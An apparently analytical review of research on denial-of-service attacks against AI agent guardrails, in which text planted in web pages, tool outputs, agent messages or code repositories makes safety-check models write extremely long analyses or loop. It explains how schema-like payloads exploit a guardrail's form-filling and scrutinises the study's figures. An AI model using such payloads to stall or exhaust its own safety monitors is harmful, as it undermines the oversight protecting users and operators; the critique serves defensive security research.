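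Some of the earlier attacks may have failed because of where the text was placed, not because a guardrail was reading it. Engorgio, ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb were designed as prompts for an attacker to send directly. When Kumar and colleagues used ReasoningBomb as a baseline in their tests of o1 with retrieved documents, it increased reasoning tokens by a factor of only 1.12 (their rounded token counts suggest about 1.2). Those tests involved no guardrail, and the result was almost the same as on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

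OverThink is the better test because it is designed for planted text. It increased o1's reasoning 13-fold on one set of questions but the guardrail's analysis only 1.15-fold. However, the two results come from different models. The guardrail's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has no separate reasoning stage, and even among the reasoning models that Kumar and colleagues tested, the increase on those questions ranged from 3-fold to 13-fold.

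Task confinement is a plausible explanation for the results, but the comparison has no control that tests it. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same planted decoy under two prompts, one to answer the user's question and one to judge the agent's action. If the decoy lengthened the answer but not the safety analysis, the guardrail's task would be the cause.

### How schema-following works

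Zhou and colleagues' own attack gives the guardrail more of the work it already does. Reasoning guardrails usually follow a schema, a fixed form of analysis in which the model assesses the evidence for each of several kinds of risk and then gives a verdict. Schema-following is a model's tendency to fill in any analysis structure that looks like part of its task, even one written by an attacker.

The process begins with text that resembles the guardrail's own task. The guardrail receives its instructions and the agent's record as one long sequence of tokens. Labels and formatting mark which part is which, but the model has to learn to use them to tell the parts apart, and nothing in its basic design prevents text in the record from influencing how it writes. A longer safety checklist is harder for the guardrail to treat as mere data than a puzzle on the invoice, because the checklist looks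 related to the safety check.

Next, the model adopts the planted structure and starts its analysis under the headings of the attacker's form instead of its own shorter one. If it ignores the form at this point, it writes an ordinary verdict and the attack fails. A classifier strongly trained to stop after a brief analysis is less likely to adopt the form.

Once the model has started filling in the form, each unfinished part makes it less likely to stop, as in the middle of any numbered list. The model has learned to write the verdict at the end of the form.

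The stopping formula gives a sense of the effect if parts of the form take the place of tokens. Suppose that a form has n parts of about m tokens each, and that after each part the model abandons the rest with probability q. Then

expected length = m × (1 − (1 − q)^n)/q

If a model writes 50 tokens for each part of a form and has a 5 percent chance of stopping after each part, a 4-part form produces about 185 tokens on average and a 60-part form about 950. The longer form helps the attacker less than its size suggests, because the model usually stops before the end. If the chance of stopping falls to 0.5 percent, the 60-part form produces about 2,600 tokens. The damage therefore depends on both how much structure the model adopts and how likely it is to stop before completing it.

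These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured q for a guardrail. But the calculation shows how a small input can have a large effect. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a payload of about 800 characters leads to an analysis of more than 50,000. The guardrail writes a new passage of analysis for every part of the payload instead of copying it.

Finally, once the model has filled in a few parts of the attacker's form, its context contains both the form and its own partly completed copy, which makes another heading in the same style a likely continuation. The model may also reach the end of the form and start again. If it restarts with probability r each time, it completes 1/(1 − r) passes on average. At r = 0.9, that is ten passes, or 30,000 tokens if each pass takes 3,000.

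Li and colleagues found a similar effect in their work on LoopLLM. Chat models often ignored repetition in the user's message, but when just a few repetitions were put into the model's own output, its next tokens quickly became more predictable and it began to loop. This suggests why it matters so much that the guardrail adopts the input's form. Once a heading from a web page appears in the model's own analysis, the model treats it as a pattern to continue rather than as content to inspect.

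A model can also write a long analysis without looping. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, some models wrote about twenty times their normal length without the repeated passages that the researchers count as looping. Having the model fill in a long form once can be enough.

The evidence for the four steps is uneven. The comparison with earlier methods supports the first step, since unrelated text added little. It also counts against the simpler explanation that any suspicious text makes a guardrail write more, because the strange strings and decoys were suspicious too and added a few hundred characters at most. The main evidence for the third step comes from ablations. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of a payload, measured the analysis again, and attributed the effect more to structure than to wording.

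It is still hard to tell whether the model is following a familiar schema or simply obeying an instruction. A payload that resembles a safety form is also an implicit instruction to complete it, and the model might comply with any sufficiently insistent request for a long answer. Comparing forms with the same structure, some about safety and some about an unrelated subject, would help separate these explanations. If only the safety forms worked, the attack would depend on resembling the guardrail's task.

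Besides schema-following, conflicting information about risk can prolong a safety check. In Zhou and colleagues' OpenHands test, the model that rated the risk prioritized finishing the user's task over completing a form. It wrote more because it was trying to resolve the conflict, which is closer to the backtracking that Kumar and colleagues describe.

### Attention and entropy during a loop

Zhou and colleagues also examined the internals of a guardrail model while it was looping. They report that its attention and entropy both differed from normal operation.

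Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text when it produces a new token. Each layer contains several units called attention heads. For every new token, each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one. A token with a larger weight contributes more to the head's result. The researchers located the headings in the guardrail's output, ran the finished text through the model again and recorded the weights. They then averaged the weights from response tokens to heading tokens across all layers and heads. In loops, this average was 9.6 times higher than in the baseline cases.

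The figure is consistent with the idea that the model keeps returning to its own headings, but its meaning depends on how the average treats length. A looping analysis contains many more headings than a normal one. Suppose headings make up 2 percent of the text in a normal case and 19 percent in a loop. If the researchers added up the attention weight on all headings, the total would rise almost tenfold even if the model spread its attention evenly over every token. If they averaged over individual heading tokens, the extra length would lower the figure, since a longer text leaves less weight for each token, and a rise of 9.6 times would be more striking. The paper's description fits either method.

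Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives each possible token i a probability p_i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when the model is certain and one bit when two tokens are equally likely. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over all positions and found 0.132 bits per token in loops and 0.264 bits in normal generation.

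The researchers call this an entropy collapse and conclude that the model is filling in a template mechanically rather than reasoning. "Collapse" is a strong word for a drop by half from an already low level. For a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.264 bits corresponds to probabilities of about 95.5 and 4.5 percent, and 0.132 bits to about 98.2 and 1.8 percent. The guardrail's normal writing is therefore already very predictable, as one would expect from a model that fills in a form, and it becomes more predictable in a loop.

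Low entropy alone also doesn't explain why the model fails to stop. Llama Guard is almost certain of its next token when it stops after "safe", and a model can be equally certain that another heading comes next. A more direct measurement would be the probability, at the end of each part, that the model moves on to its verdict or ends its output. Dong and colleagues made a similar measurement for Engorgio and found that the stop token's highest probability at any position fell close to zero as they optimized the prompt. Zhou and colleagues don't report an equivalent figure for guardrails.

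Both of their results are correlations. Attention to headings might keep the loop going, or a loop with another cause might produce many headings, which then attract attention. The researchers don't state how many cases they averaged, and the averages describe loops, so they may not apply to models that fill in a long form once and stop. One version of the researchers' search for payloads also used both measures to choose among candidates. Payloads from that version would tend to show high attention and low entropy because the search selected for those traits, so they aren't independent evidence that the two signs matter.

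The LoopLLM result is closer to evidence of causation, because Li and colleagues changed the output themselves and then saw entropy fall. But they did this with simple repetition in chat models, not with safety-analysis headings in a guardrail.

### An experiment that would test causation

Researchers could test the role of headings by blocking attention to them while a guardrail writes. They would need a guardrail with public parameters and inputs known to make it loop. As soon as the model finished a heading, they would block all later tokens from attending to it in every layer, because any token that had already attended to the heading could pass the information on to later ones.

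To test whether a guardrail's own headings keep it writing, researchers would block those headings in one run and the same number of ordinary tokens, at similar positions, in a control run. They would record the length of the analysis and, after each part, the probability that the model moves on to a verdict. If the headings keep the model writing, blocking them should bring the verdict forward by much more than blocking ordinary tokens does. If the length barely changes, the high attention to the headings is probably a by-product of the loop.

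The test would also need a control on harmless inputs, because hiding the headings from the model could disrupt its writing in general. An analysis that ended early for that reason would reveal little about loops. The harmless runs should still end in the correct verdict at about the usual length.

Another run could leave the headings visible but block the attacker's text after the model has written its first few parts. If the output immediately returned to normal length, that would mean the loop depends on the planted text throughout. If the model kept going, its own output would be sustaining the loop, and deleting the payload partway through a check would not stop it.

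## Whether a short-verdict classifier can be pushed past its stopping point

Schema-following can only use a lot of compute if the guardrail keeps writing. Short-verdict classifiers are a good test of how well training for brevity protects a guardrail. Zhou and colleagues report that ShieldAgent wrote 18.42 times its normal number of tokens when they planted a payload and also forced the model to continue past its normal stopping point. An attacker who can only plant text cannot force the model to continue this way.

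### The measurement

The agent worked in OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic desktop tasks such as handling email and managing files. Before each action, ShieldAgent checks whether the action's target is on the screen, whether the action complies with the safety policy, and whether the resulting state would be safe. All three checks receive the full text of the agent's observations, so one payload reaches all of them.

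| | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the target | about 170 tokens | 4,096 tokens (the cap) |
| Check of the action | about 170 tokens | 1,092 tokens |
| Check of the resulting state | about 170 tokens | 4,096 tokens (the cap) |
| Total output | 504 tokens | 9,284 tokens |
| Total time | 12.4 s | 178.6 s |

The time rose by a factor of 14.4, less than the token count did, because part of each check's time does not depend on output length. If that fixed time stayed the same under attack, the two totals imply about 19 milliseconds per output token and 2.9 seconds of fixed time for the three checks together. The real split is probably a little different, since the payload also gave the model more to read. The paper's introduction lists "18×" for OSWorld among its latency figures, but in the results that number is the increase in tokens.

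Zhou and colleagues estimate that the checks would take 24 to 36 minutes over a task of 8 to 12 actions. The estimate multiplies the 178.6 seconds by the number of actions, so it assumes that the payload stays in view throughout and causes the same delay every time. They selected 20 desktop tasks and tried several positions for the payload, but they report only one set of figures, broken down for a single action, so it is unknown how much the result varied between tasks.

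### Which ShieldAgent it was

Two different systems share the name ShieldAgent, and Zhou and colleagues cite one but appear to have run the other.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a peer-reviewed ICML paper, describes a pipeline that uses GPT-4o to turn policy documents into logical rules in advance. When an agent proposes an action, the pipeline retrieves the rules for that kind of action and uses models and software tools to check which of their conditions hold. It then calculates two probabilities, one with the action taken and one without, and labels the action safe if the difference is large enough. Because the verdict comes from that calculation, there is no short written answer for an attacker to prolong. The pipeline's two specially trained models are based on InternVL2-2B, a small model that reads images and text. On the paper's own benchmark, the pipeline makes about 10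 calls to GPT-4o per case and takes 31 to 34 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues describe a much simpler model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that writes a brief analysis and the answer "safe" or "unsafe", each under a label in square brackets. This description closely matches a judge that Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained for *Agent-SafetyBench*, a benchmark that measures how safely agents behave. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 records of agents at work, each with a human label and an explanation written by GPT-4o. In its Hugging Face model card, the research group (account name thu-coai) calls the judge ShieldAgent. *AgentAuditor* (2025), which uses the judge as a baseline, also identifies it as a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B.

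The match is not exact:

- The judge gives its answer first and its analysis second, while Zhou and colleagues describe the reverse order.
- The judge assesses a complete record once, after the agent has finished. Zhou and colleagues run three checks before every action.
- Their payload lists nine risk categories, which they describe as ShieldAgent's own. Agent-SafetyBench has eight, and the benchmark of Chen and colleagues has seven.

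Zhou and colleagues may have used the judge with three prompts of their own and a new output format. Even so, the shared base model and output labels make it by far the more likely candidate.

If so, the experiment is weak evidence about the ICML system, because that system's compute use depends on different things. In its published algorithm, planning repeats until every condition in a rule has a truth value, so both the number of model calls and the length of each call can vary. A cap on the tokens in one call would not limit the total. Nobody has reported a compute-exhaustion test of the system.

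### What kept the model writing

The judge is brief because of its training examples. Each of the 4,000 examples contains a label and an explanation that ends, and none could be longer than 2,500 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that this training makes fine-tuned classifiers resist a payload on its own. They got their long outputs by "forcing continued generation past its trained stopping point", but don't explain how.

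The serving software, which runs the model and returns its text, can make a model continue past its stopping point in several ways. An operator can set the software to ignore the stop token, so the model writes until it reaches the cap. The software can also rule out the stop token until the output reaches a minimum length. A third way is to remove the stop token from a finished output and send the text back for the model to continue. Engineers have ordinary reasons for such settings, such as comparing the speed of two servers, which requires outputs of equal length.

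A minimum length is easy to add to the simple model of stopping. If the software rules out stopping for the first M tokens, and the model then has a chance h of stopping at each token,

expected length ≈ M + 1/h

With M = 1,000 and h = 1/170, a check would take about 1,170 tokens instead of 170, whatever the input said.

The middle check ended at 1,092 tokens, well short of the cap, so the software probably did not ignore the stop token throughout. It may instead have enforced a minimum length below 1,092 tokens. In that case, the other two checks passed the same minimum and continued to the cap.

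That extra length may come from the missed stopping point rather than from the payload. A model that could not stop at its usual place is already writing text unlike anything in its training, and it may not reach another point where an ending is likely. In two of the three checks, the outputs were also longer than any complete training example.

Separating the payload's effect from that of forced continuation would take four measurements, of which the paper reports two:

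| | Model stops normally | Forced continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless input | 504 tokens | Not reported |
| Input with payload | Not reported | 9,284 tokens |

If forced continuation on a harmless input also produced about 9,000 tokens, the payload would have contributed almost nothing to the 18.42-fold increase. If it produced 3,000, the payload would account for most of the increase. The harmless input should be as long as the one with the payload, because the payload has 6,766 characters (perhaps 1,700 tokens) and input length might itself affect when the model stops.

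Zhou and colleagues say the payload led the model to fill the extra space with structured analysis, where it might otherwise have repeated itself meaninglessly. This affects what the output contains but doesn't show that the payload made it longer, and a meaningless token takes as long to compute as a useful one.

The other empty cell would directly test whether training a guardrail to be brief protects it. Without a number there, "resists" could mean no increase or an increase too small to report. Brevity may not be enough. TS-Guard-8B, a guardrail model from the ToolSafe project, normally writes about 950 characters (some 240 tokens), not much more than one ShieldAgent check, yet payloads alone made its analysis roughly 40 to 50 times longer.

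That comparison is not entirely fair to TS-Guard-8B, because Zhou and colleagues optimized their payloads on it. But ShieldAgent, the judge from Agent-SafetyBench, is also public, so an attacker could test payloads against a private copy in the same way. Zhou and colleagues do not say how hard they tried to lengthen ShieldAgent's output with text alone, so its resistance to the payloads they tried is weak evidence about payloads designed for it.

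### Why the threat model rules this out

Zhou and colleagues state in their threat model that the attacker cannot modify the guardrail service or change its serving configuration, but forced continuation requires control over one or the other. In their overview of the four agent experiments, which include the desktop test, they write that the attacker has the same capability in each, injecting text into content the agent fetches, but that capability is not enough to produce the ShieldAgent result.

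The server's operator and the program that sends the request normally control how an output ends. The operator sets defaults and limits, and the program can often set options for its request, such as a minimum or maximum length. For a guardrail, that program is the guardrail's own code. A document on the agent's desktop enters the request only as part of the prompt, and the server does not read options from the prompt. Text planted in the document can lower the probability the model gives the stop token, but it cannot make the software ignore that token.

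A server that ignores stop tokens ignores them for harmless inputs too, which weakens any defense of the experiment as a test of a badly configured server. Operators do make such mistakes, and a setting left over from a speed test could plausibly reach a live system. But every check would then be slow from the first day, which would be a serious problem for the operator even without an attacker. A payload's amplification would also look much smaller, since the baseline would already be close to the cap.

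An attacker might instead gain some control over the request options, for instance if an application passes them on from its users without checking them. This security flaw gives the attacker much more power than the ability to plant text, because someone who can set the output length can request long outputs directly and has little need for a payload.

The experiment shows what happens when a short-verdict classifier fails to stop, whatever the reason. Three checks that normally take 12 seconds take three minutes, and the agent waits. An operator can use that figure to judge how much damage a wrong setting or a future payload that overcomes the training could do. The experiment doesn't establish whether such a payload exists.

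### How the cap determines the ratio

Even with full control over the stop token, an attacker cannot make a check write more than the generation cap allows. For a guardrail that runs k checks per action, each with a cap of T tokens, and that normally writes B tokens in total,

highest possible token amplification = k × T / B

For ShieldAgent this gives 3 × 4,096 / 504, or about 24.4. The measured ratio of 18.42 is three quarters of that maximum, and it falls short only because the middle check ended early. The two checks that reached the cap account for 88 percent of the tokens written under attack, so the ratio depends heavily on the cap, which the researchers either chose or left at its default.

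To see how heavily, suppose that the same two checks always run to the cap and the middle one always ends at 1,092 tokens, unless the cap stops it sooner. The attack would then have produced these results:

| Generation cap per check | Tokens under attack | Token amplification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,536 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2,048 | 5,188 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| 4,096 (as measured) | 9,284 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
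| 8,192 | 17,476 | 34.7 | 48.8 |

The last row is the most speculative, because an output that reaches 4,096 tokens might stop before 8,192. The first row is the most relevant in practice, since the sample code in the model card from thu-coai limits the output to 512 new tokens. With that cap, and the timing estimated above, forced continuation would have raised the time for three checks from 12.4 seconds to about 32. That is still an annoying delay before every action, but it is a long way from three minutes. (A cap also has to leave room for the longest analysis a guardrail legitimately needs.)

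Time has a similar but slightly lower ceiling, because the fixed part of each check does not grow. At 19 milliseconds per token plus 2.9 seconds, three checks that all reached 4,096 tokens would take about 235 seconds, or 19 times the normal 12.4.

The formula also clarifies what the three checks contribute. Zhou and colleagues describe them as a threefold attack multiplier and write that they compound the effect into the 18.42. But the normal total, B, already includes all three checks. If each check normally writes b tokens, B equals k × b, and the ceiling becomes

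k × T / (k × b) = T / b

The number of checks does not inflate the growth factor of 18.42, which is the average of the factors for the three checks taken separately (about 24.4, 6.5 and 24.4). Running three checks triples the tokens the operator pays for, with or without an attack. It also triples the wait if the checks run one after another, and the timings suggest they do. Running them in parallel could cut the wait to that of the slowest check, about 80 seconds, if the server had spare capacity.

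Because b is in the denominator, the guardrails with the shortest normal outputs have the highest ceilings. Llama Guard's answer to a harmless conversation is about two tokens long, counting the stop token. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, forced continuation could amplify its output about 2,000-fold, but that of a reasoning guardrail that normally writes 1,000 tokens only 4.1-fold, even though both would write 4,096 tokens. With the cap of 40 in Meta's sample code, Llama Guard's ceiling would still be 20, slightly above ShieldAgent's measured ratio, but 40 tokens take only about a second. A ratio given without the absolute number of tokens or seconds can therefore make the guardrail that uses the least compute look the most vulnerable.

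### Guardrails with no output to extend

Some guardrails avoid the problem because their verdict doesn't depend on a written output of variable length. The two common ways to build one from a language model differ in how firmly they rule out a longer output.

In the first, the software takes the verdict from the probabilities of the first token, as it can with Llama Guard. The cap is effectively one token, so T and b are both 1 and the highest possible amplification is 1. This limit holds only because the software stops generation there. Someone who could change the serving configuration, as in the ShieldAgent experiment, could remove it, although the software would already have its verdict after the first token.

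A developer can replace the model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a classification head, a much smaller layer that scores each possible verdict. A model with only this head has no stop token or generation loop, so forced continuation cannot work on it.

Both designs still have to read the payload, so the attacker can make them use more compute only by planting more text, and a limit on input length would cap that.

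The main objection to short-verdict classifiers is that they may judge less accurately. Zhou and colleagues argue that classifiers with fixed categories of harm handle known attacks well but miss attacks whose individual steps all look harmless. This objection is partly about what a model has learned and how much of the record it sees. A 7-billion-parameter model with a classification head can read the same record as one that writes an analysis, but it can't work through a difficult case in writing before it decides.

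The judge from Agent-SafetyBench offers some evidence on how much that loss matters. In the format it was trained on, the judge writes its answer before its analysis. A language model's next token depends only on the text before it, so the analysis cannot influence the answer. Zhang, Cui and colleagues report that the judge classified 91.5 percent of 200 test records correctly, compared with 75.5 percent for GPT-4o. *AgentAuditor* suggests that the 91.5 percent is probably an overestimate, but also found the judge more accurate than GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 and the original Qwen model.

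Software could therefore stop this judge right after its answer without changing the verdict, and forced continuation then could not make the agent wait longer. The order that Zhou and colleagues describe lacks this protection.

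## What the amplification measurements show

The ShieldAgent result depended on control over the server. Zhou and colleagues' other experiments needed only planted text, and the checks became anywhere from slightly longer to more than a hundred times longer. These results are good evidence that planted text can greatly lengthen the output of many guardrails. The largest ratios are a weaker guide to the usual effect, because each describes one extreme case, and several figures in the paper do not match its tables.

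### Eight models outside a working agent

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested eight language models as guardrails without connecting them to a running agent. The test cases came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents that use software tools and includes prompt injections. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers risks such as privacy breaches and financial harm. AgentHarm consists of openly harmful tasks, such as writing malware.

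The researchers optimized their payloads on TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail model whose full output they could read, and then reused them on seven other models. They report transfer to eight models, but that count includes TS-Guard-8B. They used two methods to produce payloads and tested each on eight models and three benchmarks, which gives 48 results.

Each result is the ratio of reasoning lengths that Zhou and colleagues use to define success. The harmless input is as long as the one with the payload, so the ratio excludes any effect of input length. They call the results "token amplification" in their abstract, but they counted characters. The token and character ratios would be equal only if the number of characters per token stayed the same under attack. Text full of short labels and numbered points tends to have fewer characters per token than ordinary prose, so the token ratios could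 be somewhat higher.

The 48 ratios range from 13.2 to 63.4, with a median of about 23. Every ratio above 34 came from TS-Guard-8B or DeepSeek-V3.2. The lowest came from Kimi-K2.5, which normally produced about 1,430 characters and produced 18,892 under attack.

In 20 of the 48 results, the model went into a loop, which Zhou and colleagues define as more than ten repetitions. TS-Guard-8B and Qwen3.5-9B looped every time, while GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The length of a loop depends on the generation cap, which the description of the experiment doesn't state. The ratios for looping models may therefore partly reflect a setting, as ShieldAgent's did. This is less of a concern for the other 28 results, whose ratios still range from 13.2 to 43.8.

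Small differences between the ratios mean little, because Zhou and colleagues report a single figure for each result, without the number of test cases or the spread. The normal length also seems to vary between tables; for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has ratios of 27.7 and 31.2. The researchers describe an analysis of 33,895 characters as 16.5 times the normal length, although the main table gives that ratio for 36,921 characters.

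Payloads also worked with guardrail instructions that the researchers had not optimized them for. The researchers tested three models with the ToolSafe template and the templates of two other agent defenses, TaskShield and MELON. Compared with ToolSafe, the analyses were 13 to 18 percent shorter with TaskShield and up to 5 percent longer with MELON. One of the nine lengths, 53,074 characters, also appears in the paper as the result of a different experiment. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

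Zhou and colleagues also removed each of six parts of one payload in turn, which shortened the analysis by 43 to 83 percent. These reductions add up to far more than 100 percent, so the parts must reinforce one another. A version cut to a single section still produced an analysis 2.6 times the normal length. Unoptimized starting text produced 2,195 characters on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is about normal. Ordinary documents may therefore rarely cause such long analyses by accident, though a proper test would use real security policies and checklists.

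### Why the ratio is a poor guide to cost

The ratio measures how much a guardrail's output grew, but the operator pays for the whole output. The results below are for AgentDojo with the first of the two payload methods. Each normal length is the attacked length divided by the ratio.

| Guardrail model | Normal analysis (characters) | Analysis under attack (characters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
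| Qwen3.5-9B | about 20,900 | 482,344 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1,360 | 80,803 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 2,240 | 61,981 | 27.7 |
| TS-Guard-8B | about 950 | 42,959 | 45.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | about 1,610 | 38,644 | 24.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | about 1,430 | 36,066 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 1,310 | 28,872 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 680 | 14,103 | 20.6 |

TS-Guard-8B has almost twice the amplification ratio of Qwen3.5-9B, yet Qwen's output was about 11 times as long. Qwen's ratio is close to GPT-4o-mini's, but its output was 34 times as long. If each token is four characters and takes 20 milliseconds to generate, Qwen's analysis would take about 40 minutes and GPT-4o-mini's about 70 seconds. The two models' real speeds differ, but probably not by enough to close that gap.

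Qwen's ratio is modest because its normal analysis is already long. At the same assumed speed, Qwen would take about 100 seconds per check even without an attack, so few operators would use it in this form when an agent has to wait for the result.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, recommends reporting absolute figures alongside ratios for this reason. One of its examples is a system that answers easy inputs on a small device and sends hard ones to a server. An attack that forced inputs onto the server raised the response time to about 11 milliseconds on two sets of images. That was a 22-fold increase on one set but only a 1.5-fold increase on the other, because the system already sent more of the second set to the server before the attack.

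Like the ShieldAgent test, their survey shows how much a ratio can depend on the output limit, which can be much higher than necessary. In a machine translation study they cite, 1,370 of 1,455 public models had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

### Three working agent systems

Zhou and colleagues then planted payloads in working agent systems. They ran three such experiments besides the desktop test with ShieldAgent. Each figure in the table is a multiple of the normal value.

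| System | Where the payload was | Unit | Mean | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with NeMo Guardrails | Output of a tool | Time per check | 10.3 | 106.0 |
| LangGraph with NeMo Guardrails | Message from another agent | Time per check | 8.0 | 148.2 |
| LangGraph with NeMo Guardrails | Memory shared by the agents | Time per check | 3.3 | 27.8 |
| LangGraph with NeMo Guardrails | The user's instruction | Time per check | 1.6 | 3.4 |
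| BrowserGym with WebGuard | Web page | Time per check | 27.6 | 131 (whole task) |
| OpenHands | Code repository, most effective location | Reasoning tokens | 25.9 | 36.3 |
| OpenHands | Code repository, second location | Reasoning tokens | 11.9 | 20.7 |
| OpenHands | Code repository, least effective location | Reasoning tokens | 5.5 | 13.2 |

The gap between mean and peak is widest in LangGraph, which is also the source of the paper's headline figure of 148.

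### Several agents passing messages

LangGraph is a framework for building systems in which several agents pass work to one another. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to such systems, examined each message before the next agent received it. The guardrail model, Qwen3.5-Flash, wrote an analysis and then rated how harmful the message was. The researchers used 25 tasks in five fields.

The slowest check took 730.8 seconds, 148.2 times as long as normal, which implies a normal time of about 5 seconds. It was on a message from another agent, and the mean slowdown for that channel was 8.0 times. If that mean covers 25 checks, one per task, their slowdowns would add up to 200. The slowest check would account for 148.2 of that, leaving an average of about 2.2 for the other 24.

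Zhou and colleagues don't say how many checks each mean covers. There must have been at least 19, because fewer could not average 8.0 with one at 148.2. They tested three ways of connecting the agents, so there may have been 75, in which case the other 74 would average about 6.1. A typical check probably took two to six times as long as normal, which is a noticeable delay but much shorter than twelve minutes.

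The increase in token use also varied widely by field, averaging 12.3-fold for healthcare tasks, 7.7-fold for research in public sources, 5.0-fold for finance, 2.3-fold for software development and 1.3-fold for law. The highest ratio in any legal task was 2.8. The paper doesn't explain these differences, and with about five tasks per field, a few unusual tasks could account for much of the variation.

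The mean is 5.7 across both the five fields and the four channels, as it should be if every group had the same number of tests. That makes 5.7 a better summary of the experiment's token use than the peak of 115.8, although the average includes the user's instruction, where the attacker in Zhou and colleagues' threat model cannot write.

The peak in time is harder to interpret than the peak in tokens. Time should normally grow by a smaller factor than tokens, as it did with ShieldAgent, but on the agent-message channel the highest time ratio was 148.2 and the highest token ratio was 115.2. On the tool channel, the token ratio peaked at almost the same level, 115.8, but the time ratio peaked at only 106.0. The time peaks could differ because of network delays, a busy server, slower generation as the text grew, or different normal times for the tasks, so the 148.2 does not purely measure the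 guardrail's extra output.

Agents in these systems often rewrite text before passing it on. Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting removed some parts of their payloads but left others working. In one case, it strengthened the effect, and the guardrail's analysis grew from 135 characters to 20,425 after an agent had reformatted the text. That ratio of 151 is higher than any in the main experiment, but the analysis is less than half as long as TS-Guard-8B's on AgentDojo.

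### Shopping on a website

BrowserGym is a framework for agents that operate a web browser. Zhou and colleagues built a ten-page online shop and had an agent attempt ten tasks, such as searching for products and checking out. WebGuard reviewed each action with no memory of earlier steps, so the payload had to work anew each time. GPT-4o-mini was the agent's model and, as the matching figures in the transfer test show, also the guardrail's.

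Without a timeout, the average check took 35.28 seconds under attack, 27.6 times the normal 1.28 seconds. Token use rose 39.3-fold, from 793 to 31,203 per task. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an increase per check, but their table lists tokens per task, so the ratio also includes any change in the number of checks per task.

The ten tasks used about 312,000 tokens under attack, and one checkout task accounted for 168,045 of them, or 54 percent. The other nine averaged about 16,000 tokens each, roughly 20 times the normal average of 793. (The comparison is approximate because the normal average includes the checkout task.) The 39.3-fold average increase across all ten therefore overstates the effect on most of the tasks.

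The figure of 1,310.8 seconds, or nearly 22 minutes, also comes from the checkout task. According to Zhou and colleagues' description of the task, that time covers 15 checks, which averaged about 87 seconds each, but they present it as the time for a single check that should have taken 10 seconds.

The ratio of 131 that the paper reports for this task comes from both slower checks and more of them. It implies a normal total of 10 seconds for the task, enough for about eight checks at 1.28 seconds each. If the checks normally took that average time, the attack made each one about 68 times slower and nearly doubled their number. The paper doesn't explain the additional checks. The agent may have tried again after the guardrail blocked an action, or it may have taken a different route through the shop.

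The results table also lists five timeouts for the condition that had no timeout. Perhaps the software that called the model had its own time limit. If so, some checks ended early, and the averages for this condition are a little too low.

### Working on a code repository

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenHands, the coding agent that rates the risk of its own actions, with DeepSeek-V3.2 on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects. A normal action took about 84 reasoning tokens and 9.2 seconds. The payload was most effective when the agent read it early, because the text then stayed in the record for every later action.

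The number of tasks tested is unclear. The text and a chart caption give 20, but the results table lists three for each location, and its figures fit three well. In the least effective location, the mean ratio is 5.5, so three tasks would total 16.5. The highest ratio is 13.2, which would leave an average of about 1.7 for the other two tasks. This agrees with the table's entry that only one task in three exceeded a ratio of 3. If the means cover only three tasks each, they are rough estimates.

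Zhou and colleagues also write that the attack raised the time for the safety checks in one task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. This looks like a projection, because multiplication alone reproduces both numbers:

15 actions × 9.2 seconds = 138 seconds

138 seconds × 25.9 = 3,574 seconds, or 59.6 minutes

The 59 minutes in the second line is probably too high. It multiplies time by the increase in tokens, which would be right only if all 9.2 seconds went into writing reasoning tokens. That is unlikely with only 84 of them per action. At 25 milliseconds per token, they would take about 2 seconds, and the rest would go to reading the record, writing the action and other work. A 25.9-fold increase would add about 2,100 tokens, or 52 seconds, to each action, so fifteen actions would take about 15 minutes. The true figure depends on the speed of the server.

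The OpenHands results are also weak evidence about commercial coding agents. Zhou and colleagues chose OpenHands because they could not see the output of commercial guardrails. They write that Claude Code's auto mode has a similar design, but it uses a separate classifier.

### From a slow check to a slow agent

A user notices the delay to the whole task, which is smaller in proportion than the delay to the check. Gu and colleagues give a formula for this. If a check normally takes up a share f of the total time, and an attack makes it A times slower, then

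slowdown of the whole = 1 + f × (A − 1)

If one step of a web agent normally takes 10 seconds and WebGuard's check takes 1.28 of them, the share f is 0.128. When the check takes 27.6 times as long, the whole step takes 4.4 times as long, or 44 seconds. The formula holds only if the parts run one after another and nothing else changes, so it would not count the extra checks in the checkout task, for example.

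The survey includes measurements of an attack on the object-tracking part of a self-driving car's software. The attack slowed that part by a factor of 453.8 on average, but the whole camera system by a factor of only 28.4.

The formula can also show how much amplification an attacker needs. If a step normally takes T seconds and has a deadline of D seconds, it misses the deadline only when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

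The 10-second step would miss a 30-second deadline only if the check became more than 16.6 times slower. WebGuard's mean of 27.6 exceeds that, but a tenfold slowdown would still meet the deadline. If the check took half of the step's normal time, a fivefold slowdown would reach the deadline. Zhou and colleagues report how long the checks take but not how long the agents' other work takes, so readers can't make this calculation for those agents.

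### Transfer between models

Zhou and colleagues optimized a payload on Qwen3.5-9B, then ran WebGuard's instructions on three models to test whether the same payload works on different models.

| Guardrail model | Token amplification | Time amplification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.3 | 27.6 |
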